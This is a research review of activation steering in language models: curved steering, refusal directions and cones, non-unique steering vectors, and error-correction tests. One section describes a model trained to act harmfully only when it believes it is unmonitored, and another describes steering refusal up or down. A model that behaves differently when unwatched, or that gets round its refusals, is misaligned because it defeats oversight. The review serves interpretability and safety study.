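Power-seeking and rudeness have no agreed sequence of values like the days of the week, so a researcher cannot fit a curve through them in the same way. The method that Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose does not need such a sequence. It still subtracts one mean from another, but in different coordinates:

1. Map the activations into a new space that reflects products of their entries. The method uses kernel principal component analysis, with the similarity between activations x and y given by (x·y + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3.
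2. Subtract the class means in that space, and move a new activation along the difference.
3. Find the ordinary activation that approximately corresponds to the new position, and add back whatever the mapping had lost.

A straight step in the new space corresponds to a curved path in the original space, and the path's direction and length can vary with the input. If p is 1, the method becomes linear.

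To test the effect of curvature, Raval and colleagues generated two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere and embedded them in 512 dimensions. They gave the sphere a radius of 10/κ, varying the curvature setting κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. When κ was below about 2, straight and curved steering performed similarly. When it was above about 8, straight steering carried points far from the sphere, while the curved method remained stable. Across all settings, the curved method roughly matched or beat straight steering at getting close to the target class's mean 72.9% of the time.

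These thresholds do not carry over to language models. The effect of a step on a sphere depends on its length relative to the radius, and for the same strength this ratio is 80 times larger at κ = 8 than at κ = 0.1. Strengths also can't be compared directly between the two methods, because each scales its vector to length 1 in its own space.

The evidence that real activations are this strongly curved is weaker than it looks. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress activations, then divided the length of the shortest path through the data by the straight-line distance between the compressed codes. They interpret ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat space. But the path length is in the units of the activations and the straight-line distance is in the units of the codes, so a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even in a perfectly flat space.

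### Do the gains hold on open-ended text?

Raval and colleagues compared their method with a difference in means on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the rise in the probability of the matching answer. For open-ended answers, another language model rated the trait from 0 to 100, and the table shows the rise in that rating.

| Behaviour | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi, straight | Phi, curved |
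|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice (percentage points)* | | | | |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| *Open-ended text (rating points)* | | | | |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

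The curved method did better than the straight vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but not reliably in open-ended text. In Llama, it did worse on three of the four traits, and its average rise was 27.9 points, compared with 49.4 for the straight vector. In Phi, it did better on two traits, worse on one and the same on one, with an average of 91.3, compared with 80.3 for the straight vector.

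The Phi results need some caution. A rise of 100 points means every unsteered answer scored 0 and every steered answer scored 100. The ratings cover only the trait, so a barely coherent answer could still score highly. The two halves of the table also use different behaviours, so the behaviours as well as the format may explain the change in results.

The experiments on numbers and weekdays don't show whether one straight direction is enough, because both measured only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts that still need testing, and say these concepts are likely to have subtler effects on behaviour.

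### Refusal: one direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) made refusal the standard example of a one-direction concept. For each chat model, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. The paper concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but adding the vector can provide evidence only that it is sufficient.

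Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found such directions by gradient descent. Instead of averaging activations, they adjusted a vector until adding it made the model produce a refusal. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the resulting vectors induced refusal more effectively than the difference in means. They then searched for whole cones of directions. A cone contains every sum

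r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the basis vectors bᵢ are perpendicular to each other and no λᵢ is negative. The training rewards a cone if directions sampled from anywhere inside it control refusal. Two directions in such a cone can be perpendicular and still have the same effect.

A cone would help explain why averaging works for refusal. If different harmful requests shift activations along different directions in the cone, the average is a sum of those shifts with no negative weights, so it lies in the cone too. The pair differences could point in considerably different directions, and the mean would still induce refusal.

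However, a single direction could also explain why a whole cone of directions works when added. Suppose a later layer detects refusal only from the activation's component along one direction w. Adding any vector with a positive dot product with w increases that component, and a vector whose cosine with w is 0.5 only has to be twice as long as one along w to have the same effect. The optimisation also depended on the original vector, because Wollschläger and colleagues used difference-in-means steering to produce the refusals used as training targets.

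Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leaves the model's use of the other unchanged across layers. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because a later layer can read from one direction and write to the other. They report that several refusal directions pass. A single mechanism explains this result less easily than it explains the existence of a cone.

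### Different reasons for refusing

A model may refuse because a request is harmful, because it lacks some ability, or because the question is incomplete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) built 11 difference-in-means vectors from different kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts on each side. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The small samples could account for some of the difference, but most of the vectors used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes them more alike.

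Steering with almost any of these vectors made the model refuse nearly everything. By design, unsteered models refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests in the test set. With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the vector. The vectors differed in the style of refusal they produced. A vector from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

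Joad and colleagues describe refusal as a single control knob that many directions can turn. But at these strengths, most rates are so close to 100% that differences between the vectors would hardly show. One exception was the vector from incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which gave refusal rates of 50% and 47%, no higher than without steering.

In a sparse autoencoder, some features were active for many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject. The different vectors may therefore have similar effects because they combine a shared core with different additions.

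Different methods can find quite different refusal directions even from the same examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares refusals with wrong answers. The mean difference has 96% of its length in the plane of the two main components of variation, where wrong answers vary most, while a linear probe's direction has only 47% of its length there. The cosine between the two directions can therefore be at most 0.70. In the same study, steering along the probe direction and steering along a sparse autoencoder feature produced different kinds of activation but indistinguishable behaviour, so a normal-looking refusal does not prove that the activation stayed in its normal region.

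### How a refusal vector acts on later layers

If different vectors control the same variable inside the model, they should act through the same parts of it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For every token of the response, they estimated how much the change steering made to each connection between components contributed to the change in the next token. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. They examined only prompts on which steering had worked, so the results don't explain why it fails on others.

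A steering vector could affect attention scores, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, or values, which determine what information it takes. Cheng and colleagues added a difference-in-means vector to make the models refuse harmless requests, while blocking its effect on either the scores or the values. The table gives the share of these requests that the models refused.

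| Blocked effect | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| All effects on attention scores | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| All effects on attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Direct effect on attention values only | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Direct effect on feed-forward steps | 71% | 47% | 38% |

The vector mostly changes what information attention passes on and hardly changes where that information comes from. This helps explain why a constant vector can work on many prompts. When the attention scores are fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of values. Apart from the rescaling before each layer, the vector's direct contribution to a value is the vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so it is the same for every prompt. But the feed-forward steps also matter and are nonlinear, so the whole effect is not linear.

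Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors in Gemma and Llama. The three vectors in each model had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of connections they acted through overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10%. These results support the idea that different directions act through a shared mechanism.

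The study does not test Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions. If those also acted through the same connections, several directions would feed into one main refusal mechanism. Otherwise, the model would have more than one. Cheng and colleagues also steered at only one layer per model, and they warn that some findings may be specific to refusal.

### When is a straight line close enough?

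Short steps are safest, because the gap between a line and a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the step. To move a long way along a curve, a researcher can take several short steps and re-estimate the direction after each. A multiplier well above 1 is risky even when the two means are close together, because it moves activations past the positive mean, where the examples give no information about the curve.

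A straight line also causes fewer problems when a concept has only two values. A model that either refuses or complies does not need a meaningful state halfway between the two, so it matters little if the line passes through an unusual region. But the means can be misleading if each class is spread along a curve. The mean of points spread evenly around half a circle lies only 0.64 of the radius from the centre, so adding the vector would move a typical activation towards a point that resembles none of the positive examples.

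For a concept with intermediate values, researchers can estimate the curvature before steering. They can measure how far the average activation for the middle value lies from the midpoint of the averages for the two extremes, then divide by the distance between those two averages. If the values are evenly spaced, the result is 0 for a straight line, about 0.13 for a 60-degree arc and 0.5 for a half circle. Splitting the examples in two and repeating the measurement on each half would show how much of the result is sampling noise.

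The effect of a bend depends on how strongly later layers respond to its direction, so a straight line may be a poor approximation even when curvature in this sense is low, and a large bend may be harmless. Comparing outputs is therefore also useful. For flattery, a researcher could write mildly flattering answers and check whether steering at half the usual multiplier produces similar ones. If it instead produced a mixture of blunt and gushing answers, or text unlike either, the straight line would be a poor approximation even though the full vector worked.

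## Can quite different vectors do the same job?

Quite different vectors can steer a model in much the same way, but most of the clear examples come from optimisation, not from subtracting means. Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors, for instance, had low cosine similarities but acted through almost the same connections. A more general argument is that steering experiments can never single out one vector, because part of what a vector adds may have no effect on later layers.

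### Why outputs cannot determine the vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's outputs are enough to determine the direction of a steering vector. They argue that they are not. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output logit changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. It has four steps:

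1. At a small steering strength α, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv.
2. Suppose some nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v + v₀ changes the logits exactly as v does.
4. The same holds for v + βv₀ with any number β, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. They all point in different directions, unless v₀ lies on the same line as v.

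If later layers use only the first two of an activation's three entries, the steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. Collecting more steered text would not help choose between them, because the third entry never affects the text.

The algebra is correct, but it allows less variety than "infinitely many vectors" suggests. Every vector in the family has the same effective part, and v₀ has no effect by itself. Only one vector in the family has no ignored component. In this example it is (1, 2, 0), which is also the shortest. The proof would also hold for a model with a single direction for formality, because one could add anything the model ignores to that direction.

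The proof is also only about outputs. Someone computing a difference in means uses the activations as well, and with enough examples these determine a single vector. The outputs can't show which other vectors would have worked equally well.

### Do all inputs share a null space?

The Jacobian depends on the input, but the proof uses one Jacobian at a time. For v + v₀ to replace v everywhere, v₀ must have no effect on later layers for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the Jacobian's null space is largely the same across prompts, but they do not measure this.

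They estimate that the output on a given prompt depends on only 57 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B. If these dimensions were the same on every prompt, the rest would never affect the output. If they were unrelated from one prompt to the next, 72 prompts would cover all of Llama's dimensions and 15 would cover all of Qwen's, leaving no shared null space.

The estimates are doubtful because they come from the activations on 200 prompts rather than from the Jacobian. They describe the directions in which activations vary, which may not be the directions that affect later layers. A sample of 200 prompts also can't reveal more than 200 directions of variation. The two estimates imply that the null space takes up 98.6% of Llama's dimensions and 93.2% of Qwen's, but the paper gives a range of 86% to 94%. An earlier version gave 20% to 25%.

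There may be no exact null space. A model has far more output logits than activation entries, so every direction could affect the logits at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath respond that the effect of most directions is negligible. That is plausible, but the effect stays negligible only if β is not too large. If later layers respond to v₀ a thousandth as strongly as to v, adding a v₀ as long as v makes almost no difference, but adding one a thousand times longer changes the logits as much as v does.

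### Adding random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction at the middle layer of the two models. They built difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each. One formality pair contrasted a request for a professional email with a request to text a friend. Braun estimates that most behaviours need 100 to 150 pairs for a stable vector, so these vectors may have been noisy.

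They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to v, and steered with the sum. Classifiers scored the resulting text for each trait from 0 to 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the sum with v alone on 100 new prompts using Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treated any d below 0.2 as negligible.

With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 texts from the same distribution would give an average of about 0.11, so the random vectors had no clear effect.

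This is more surprising if v is short, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report its length. The addition turns v by 45 degrees if v also has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10, in which case the two vectors are hardly different.

Even a much longer random vector would not be a good test of uniqueness. Suppose formality depended on a single direction w. A random vector is almost perpendicular to w, so adding it would barely change formality, even if it changed the text in other ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a similar explanation, comparing v to a steady wind and the random vector to turbulence, which may be just as strong but doesn't push the trait in a consistent direction. This explanation doesn't require a null space and is compatible with the model having exactly one formality direction. The sum steers because it contains v. Showing that v is not unique would require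 a different vector that works without v.

A further test suggests that later layers do not ignore the random vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison with perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured how much the next-token logits changed. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector changed the logits about as much as v did.

They nevertheless take the logit results as support, because adding the perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did. In the earlier version, the ratio of the two changes was between 0.49 and 0.90. But we would expect a ratio below 1 even without a null space. If all three vectors move the logits by the same distance D in unrelated directions, adding the perpendicular vector to v changes the logits by D. Replacing v with the random vector changes them by √2 × D, because it removes one shift and introduces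 another. The ratio is therefore about 0.71.

The scores were also less similar in some of the other tests. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average d exceeded the 0.2 threshold in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. When the earlier version varied the topic, genre and type of prompt, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 across all 24 conditions. Venkatesh and Kurapath still describe these results as largely equivalent.

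### Equal scores from nearly opposite vectors

Comparing vectors from two extraction methods is closer to a real test of uniqueness, because the second vector doesn't have to contain the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations.

| Trait | Llama, cosine | Llama, d | Qwen, cosine | Qwen, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
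| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

They single out sentiment in Llama, where the cosine between the vectors was −0.54 but the sentiment scores were similar. They conclude that the extraction method does not determine a unique direction.

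But two vectors that do nothing would also receive similar scores. Ruling this out requires knowing how much each vector changed the score from its unsteered level. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores for v and for v plus a random vector at strengths from 0 to 3, but they do not state the unsteered scores or how much either of the two vectors compared here raised them.

The sentiment result gives reason to suspect that the steering was weak. A vector with a cosine of −0.54 to v has a large component pointing opposite to v. If v made the text more positive, that component should make it less positive, and the rest of the vector would have to compensate almost exactly. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment much. The earlier version also lists "perp-only" results of 95.6% to 101.5%. If these are the scores with the random vector alone, as a percentage of the scores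 with v, v steered little better than a random vector.

The comparison is also imprecise. If it used 100 prompts per vector, a d of 0.19 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.47. That range includes both no difference and a difference more than twice the threshold.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof shows why different vectors could produce the same output, but their experiments do not show that substantially different vectors steer equally well. A stronger experiment would report the unsteered score and the score for each vector, with all vectors scaled to the same length. Experiments in which researchers deliberately searched for alternative vectors provide stronger evidence that steering vectors are not unique.

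### More than 800 vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 vectors, all perpendicular to each other, that made Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat answer in computer code. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that had this effect when added at layer 8, then used gradient descent to adjust each new vector until it produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 as the original did on one prompt. After every step, the researcher removed any component along the original vector or those already found.

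The model's activations have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to each other. Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model produce code, usually in Python, and they also worked on other prompts. Later vectors increasingly led to refusals, which are the model's normal response to the original prompt.

However, the new vectors were not as good as the original. They needed a length of about 20 to work, and those the researcher shortened to 7 had no effect. A more accurate claim is that hundreds of directions can elicit code if the vectors are long enough.

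One explanation, as for the cones of refusal directions, is that all the vectors have a small component along a single code direction. The squares of perpendicular vectors' cosines with any given direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors have equal cosines with the code direction, each cosine is at most 0.035. A vector of length 20 with that cosine has a component of 0.7 along the code direction, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. This would explain why there are so many vectors and why they are longer.

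But averaging counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Averaging vectors preserves their average component along the code direction, so the result should still produce code. However, the average of the first 20 produced a refusal. A reader pointed out that averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length only 4.5. Rescaled averages did produce code again, which shows that the combined direction works but doesn't explain why the short average failed. If only the component along the code direction mattered, the total length would make no difference, so the effect must be partly nonlinear.

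The researcher and readers also suggested other explanations:

- **Redundancy.** The model may store a common concept in several directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with the rest of the activation. Less common behaviours should then have fewer vectors, but searches for science problems and for answers in the voice of an alien species also found about 800 each.
- **Different tokens.** Each vector may promote a different word that is common in code, after which the model continues with code.
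- **Unnatural activations.** The vectors may push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. Their length supports this explanation, while their success on other prompts counts against it.

The researcher proposed testing the last explanation by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether its activations contain the new vectors. A difference in means has an advantage here because it comes from two averages of ordinary activations. Gradient descent can find any direction that produces the desired output, including ones the model never uses.

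### Vectors optimised on a single example

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors that need no contrasting examples. Gradient descent adjusts each vector to make a chosen continuation of one prompt more likely or less likely, and the researchers then test that vector on other prompts.

One experiment used a model trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a single monitored scenario. Adding it changed 93.4% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. Adding it also reversed 15.9% of the choices that were already harmful, so its effect was not completely selective. The researchers picked this vector from several because it did best on the test scenarios,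 so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

The model's creators had earlier tried Contrastive Activation Addition, using only prompts on which the model behaved harmlessly. Both adding and subtracting their vector led to harmful choices. An optimised vector succeeded where a difference in means had failed, although the researchers do not compare the two under identical conditions.

Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarities with one another and varied widely in how well they worked. In the refusal experiments, the researchers also tested mixtures along the straight line between pairs of vectors, and these did no worse on the training objective.

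If both vectors work because of a small component along the same direction w, every mixture of them also has such a component. The result therefore fits a shared mechanism better than unrelated ones. It does not prove that the mechanism is linear, because a curved but connected region of successful vectors could also contain the straight line between the two.

### When one of the vectors is an average

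These searches show that optimisation can find many solutions, but not whether any of them resembles the difference in means. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) makes this comparison on tasks where a codename such as "City 12345" stands for a real concept such as London. It compares a trained vector with one computed as the average activation over many uses of the real concept minus the activation for the codename. Both performed well on new questions when the average-based vector was added at an early layer, but their cosine similarity was very low.

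Vectors retrained from different random starting points also had low cosine similarities to each other. Because the trained vectors do not share a single direction, their low similarity to the average is not evidence that the average missed some true direction. The result concerns one token of a codename and may not extend to behaviours such as sycophancy.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares manually constructed style vectors with learned ones. Over 203 samples, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds was between −0.03 and −0.05 at each of three layers. Vectors from both methods were 18% to 36% as long as the activations they were added to. The paper concludes that a privileged style direction may exist, but that steering does not require reaching it. Larger positive and negative cosines for individual samples could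 cancel out in the average, so some pairs may be less perpendicular than it suggests.

The evidence from vectors for mentioning a cue is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects, but they also found that vectors for different cues shared a direction only in the model that steering reliably changed. Successful vectors can therefore be similar, but they don't have to be.

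### What does non-uniqueness cost?

Having several vectors that produce the desired behaviour is a small problem for someone who only wants to control a model, because they can choose the one with the fewest side effects. Testing that vector on varied prompts is still worthwhile, since a component that has no effect on some prompts may affect the model's behaviour on others.

A vector that steers successfully may still be unsuitable for monitoring. Suppose activations have two entries and later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) then steer identically. But if a researcher measures the behaviour by taking an activation's dot product with each vector, the second measurement also includes the ignored entry. An activation of (0, 5) scores 0 with the first vector and 5 with the second, although later layers treat it exactly like (0, 0).

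Cosine similarity is also harder to interpret when different vectors can have the same effect. If vectors from two datasets have a low cosine similarity, they may differ only in components that later layers ignore. A researcher could check this by adding each vector to the same activations and comparing the changes at a later layer. If the changes are similar, the vectors have similar effects even though their directions differ. The same check would improve the tests of transfer between contexts.

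If several quite different vectors produce the same behaviour, this most weakens the claim that any one of them *is* the model's representation of a concept. Their success at steering does not show which of them the model uses when nobody is steering it. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest extra requirements such as sparsity or consistency between layers, but do not test whether these would identify one direction. Sparsity would not necessarily do so, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features. A researcher would also need evidence that the model's ordinary computation depends on the chosen direction more than on the alternatives.

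## Does the model itself treat these directions as special?

Language models respond more strongly to a small push along a difference-in-means direction than to an equal push along a random direction. They also respond more strongly to it than to a push along a mixture of two difference-in-means directions, by only about 6% on average but in all six models tested. Because these experiments measure how much the later layers change, rather than whether the output shows the intended behaviour, they test more directly than steering does whether the model treats these directions as special.

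### Activation plateaus and error correction

Pushing an activation from ordinary text a short way in a random direction hardly changes the activations in later layers. The change becomes large only once the push passes a certain size. Heimersheim and Mendel reported these activation plateaus in GPT-2 in 2024. The plateaus are clearer when more layers lie between the push and the measurement.

Superposition offers one explanation. At each layer, a model has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. If a layer used the false readings caused by interference, it would pass errors on to the next layer, which would add its own. Hänni and colleagues argued in a 2024 theoretical paper that a network computing in superposition must therefore suppress interference while preserving real features. Shi and colleagues also note that, for some families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network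 that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

A threshold is the simplest form of error correction. Suppose a feature has no effect on later layers when its reading is below 0.5. A push along one feature's direction then has an effect once its length reaches 0.5. A push along an equal mixture of two perpendicular feature directions must reach a length of 0.71, because each feature receives only 71% of the push. A push along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions must reach a length of about 7, because even the closest of 100,000 random feature directions has a cosine of only about 0.07 with it.

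*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) calls this pattern feature-specific error correction. If models work this way, feature directions should break the plateau first, then mixtures of features, then random directions.

### The first test on difference-in-means directions

An earlier experiment compared difference-in-means directions with random ones in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The researchers built directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell, and from male to female, using 30 matched prompts on each side. They then took activations from ten new prompts at an early layer and rotated them towards the other class without changing their length. For each angle, they measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

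The plateau ended at much smaller angles for the difference-in-means directions than for random ones. In Qwen, the English-to-Mandarin direction affected the text most at about 20 degrees, where roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The later layer's response peaked at about the same angle.

SAE directions behaved much like random ones, whether the features were the most active on each prompt, chosen at random, or active on the opposite class. The researchers took this as evidence that SAEs do not find the features a model computes with.

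A strong response does not by itself show error correction. Even in a purely linear model, some directions affect the output more than others because the weights applied to them are larger. Switching from English to Mandarin changes almost every later word, so it should produce a strong response whatever the mechanism. To test for error correction, a researcher has to separate the model's sensitivity to each direction from any difference in how it responds to pure directions and mixtures.

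### How the exponent test works

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made this separation in their follow-up. For each pair of directions, they used the following procedure:

1. Take the last-token activation a of a five-token piece of web text, usually at layer 2.
2. Adjust the two directions so that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to a. Call them u₁ and u₂.
3. Mix them in proportions set by an angle φ: u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂.
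4. Rotate the activation towards the mixture by an angle α, keeping its length the same: a(α, φ) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · u(φ).
5. Find the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest α at which the response at the second-to-last layer passes a threshold. The response is the median over 30 texts, and the threshold is half the largest response that the weaker of the two directions produces alone.
6. Repeat this for many mixtures and find the exponent p that best fits

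(sin α(φ) · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and α(φ) is the mixture's. The formula describes a superellipse. If each axis is measured in units of its own plateau-breaking angle, the curve is a circle at p = 2 and becomes squarer as p increases.

The exponent p describes how much larger sin α has to be for a mixture of two directions than for a pure direction. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, sin α has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large for an equal mixture. This factor is 1 when p = 2, so neither direction is privileged over the mixture. As p grows, the factor approaches 1.41, its value in the threshold example, where 0.71 is 1.41 times 0.5.

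Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explain why error correction in superposition needs an exponent above 2. With an exponent of exactly 2, the response is a quadratic function of the push. Such a function has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions, so it cannot single out a larger number of feature directions.

### Contrastive directions score above 2

They built 33 difference-in-means directions in Gemma 2 9B: fourteen for concepts such as gender, wealth, honesty and refusal, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They tested the 318 pairs whose cosine similarity was below 0.1. The last column of the table is calculated from the mean exponent and gives the extra push that an equal mixture needs.

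| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Median | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
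| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on a later layer, without using labelled examples. The random differences are the strictest control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed them like the difference-in-means directions, by averaging 30 differences between activations, but paired the texts at random so that no concept separated the two sides. Completely random directions are a weaker control, because a mixture of two of them is another random direction and should give an exponent near 2 in almost any model.

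The exponent also fell as they rotated each difference-in-means direction towards a random one. Over 40 pairs, the median declined steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The main result held in six models from different families, and when they changed the layers, type of text, threshold and measure of the response. The mean exponent for difference-in-means directions was always between 2.24 and 2.63.

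The effect is consistent but far from the 41% that independent thresholds would produce. The result also pools 33 directions, mostly for languages, so it does not show that the honesty or refusal direction in particular is special.

Some pairs could have an exponent above 2 without any error correction. If two directions have partly opposite effects on the later layer, those effects partly cancel in the mixture, so the mixture needs a stronger push. In a purely linear model, a cosine of −0.11 between the two effects would produce the 6% difference. Repeating each fit with one direction reversed would test this explanation, because the effects would then reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Cancellation is unlikely to explain the whole average, because the sign of a direction such as gender is arbitrary, so cancellation and reinforcement should balance out over many pairs.

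### A toy model with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also ran the test on a two-layer network that removes noise from its input and whose true features they knew in advance. With 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features, the exponent for true feature directions was between 3 and 3.4. As they rotated the directions towards random ones, the exponent fell to 2.

When the rotated directions still had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent was between 2.3 and 2.6. The values in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of directions whose true exponents are much higher. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact numbers, because the network has far fewer layers than language models and a different activation function.

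Sampling noise could explain part of such a misalignment. By the earlier sampling formula, a vector built from 30 pairs has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true mean difference if directional agreement is 0.5, but only about 0.82 if it is 0.25. If noise is lowering the exponent, building the same directions from several hundred pairs should raise it.

The toy result shows that the test can detect error correction in a network designed to perform it, but not that an exponent above 2 requires superposition. A network with a separate dimension and threshold for every feature would also respond less to mixtures. Thirty-three directions fit easily into a space with thousands of dimensions without overlapping, so ruling out such a network would require finding high exponents for more directions than there are dimensions.

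### Why the two SAE results differ

SAE directions looked like random ones in the earlier experiment but had a mean exponent of 2.28 in the follow-up. These results are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one compared how far one has to push along each direction to reach its breaking point. The exponent does not reflect that distance because its formula divides by it.

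For example, suppose two difference-in-means directions each break the plateau at 10 degrees, while two SAE directions each break it at 40 degrees. With the exponents in the table, an equal mixture of the difference-in-means directions would break it at about 10.6 degrees, and an equal mixture of the SAE directions at about 42.1 degrees. The model is much less sensitive to the SAE directions, but it still responds more to each of them than to their mixture.

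The two experiments also selected SAE features differently. The earlier one mostly used the ten features most active on each prompt, while the follow-up used the 33 features most active over 10,000 pieces of web text and tested them only in Gemma. So the earlier conclusion that models do not treat SAE directions specially was too strong. The follow-up also does not show that models privilege SAE directions less than difference-in-means directions, because the two confidence intervals overlap.

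### What else could produce these results?

A high exponent appears to be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for features by maximising the exponent, and found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

The test also cannot distinguish the target concept from a confound. If a flattery vector consisted mostly of politeness, and the model had a politeness feature, the vector could have a high exponent and still be mislabelled. An even mixture of flattery and politeness should have a lower exponent than either alone, but nobody knows what exponent a pure flattery direction would have. An exponent of 2.3 could therefore come from a pure direction with a naturally low exponent or from a mixed one.

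Plateaus may have another cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training may make models robust to small changes, with or without superposition. Ordinary activations may also lie on a curved surface, and later layers may move an activation back towards it after a small push. Difference-in-means directions would then have a large effect because they lead from one part of the surface to another. This would connect the plateaus to the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues found for weekdays and months.

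One example is weak evidence against the idea that mixtures have less effect because they leave this surface. Steering Gemma along a mixture of the wealth and gender directions made it describe a homeless woman, a sensible combination of the two concepts. But one example of coherent text does not establish where the activation lies. Measuring the distance from each perturbed activation to the nearest ordinary ones would be more informative.

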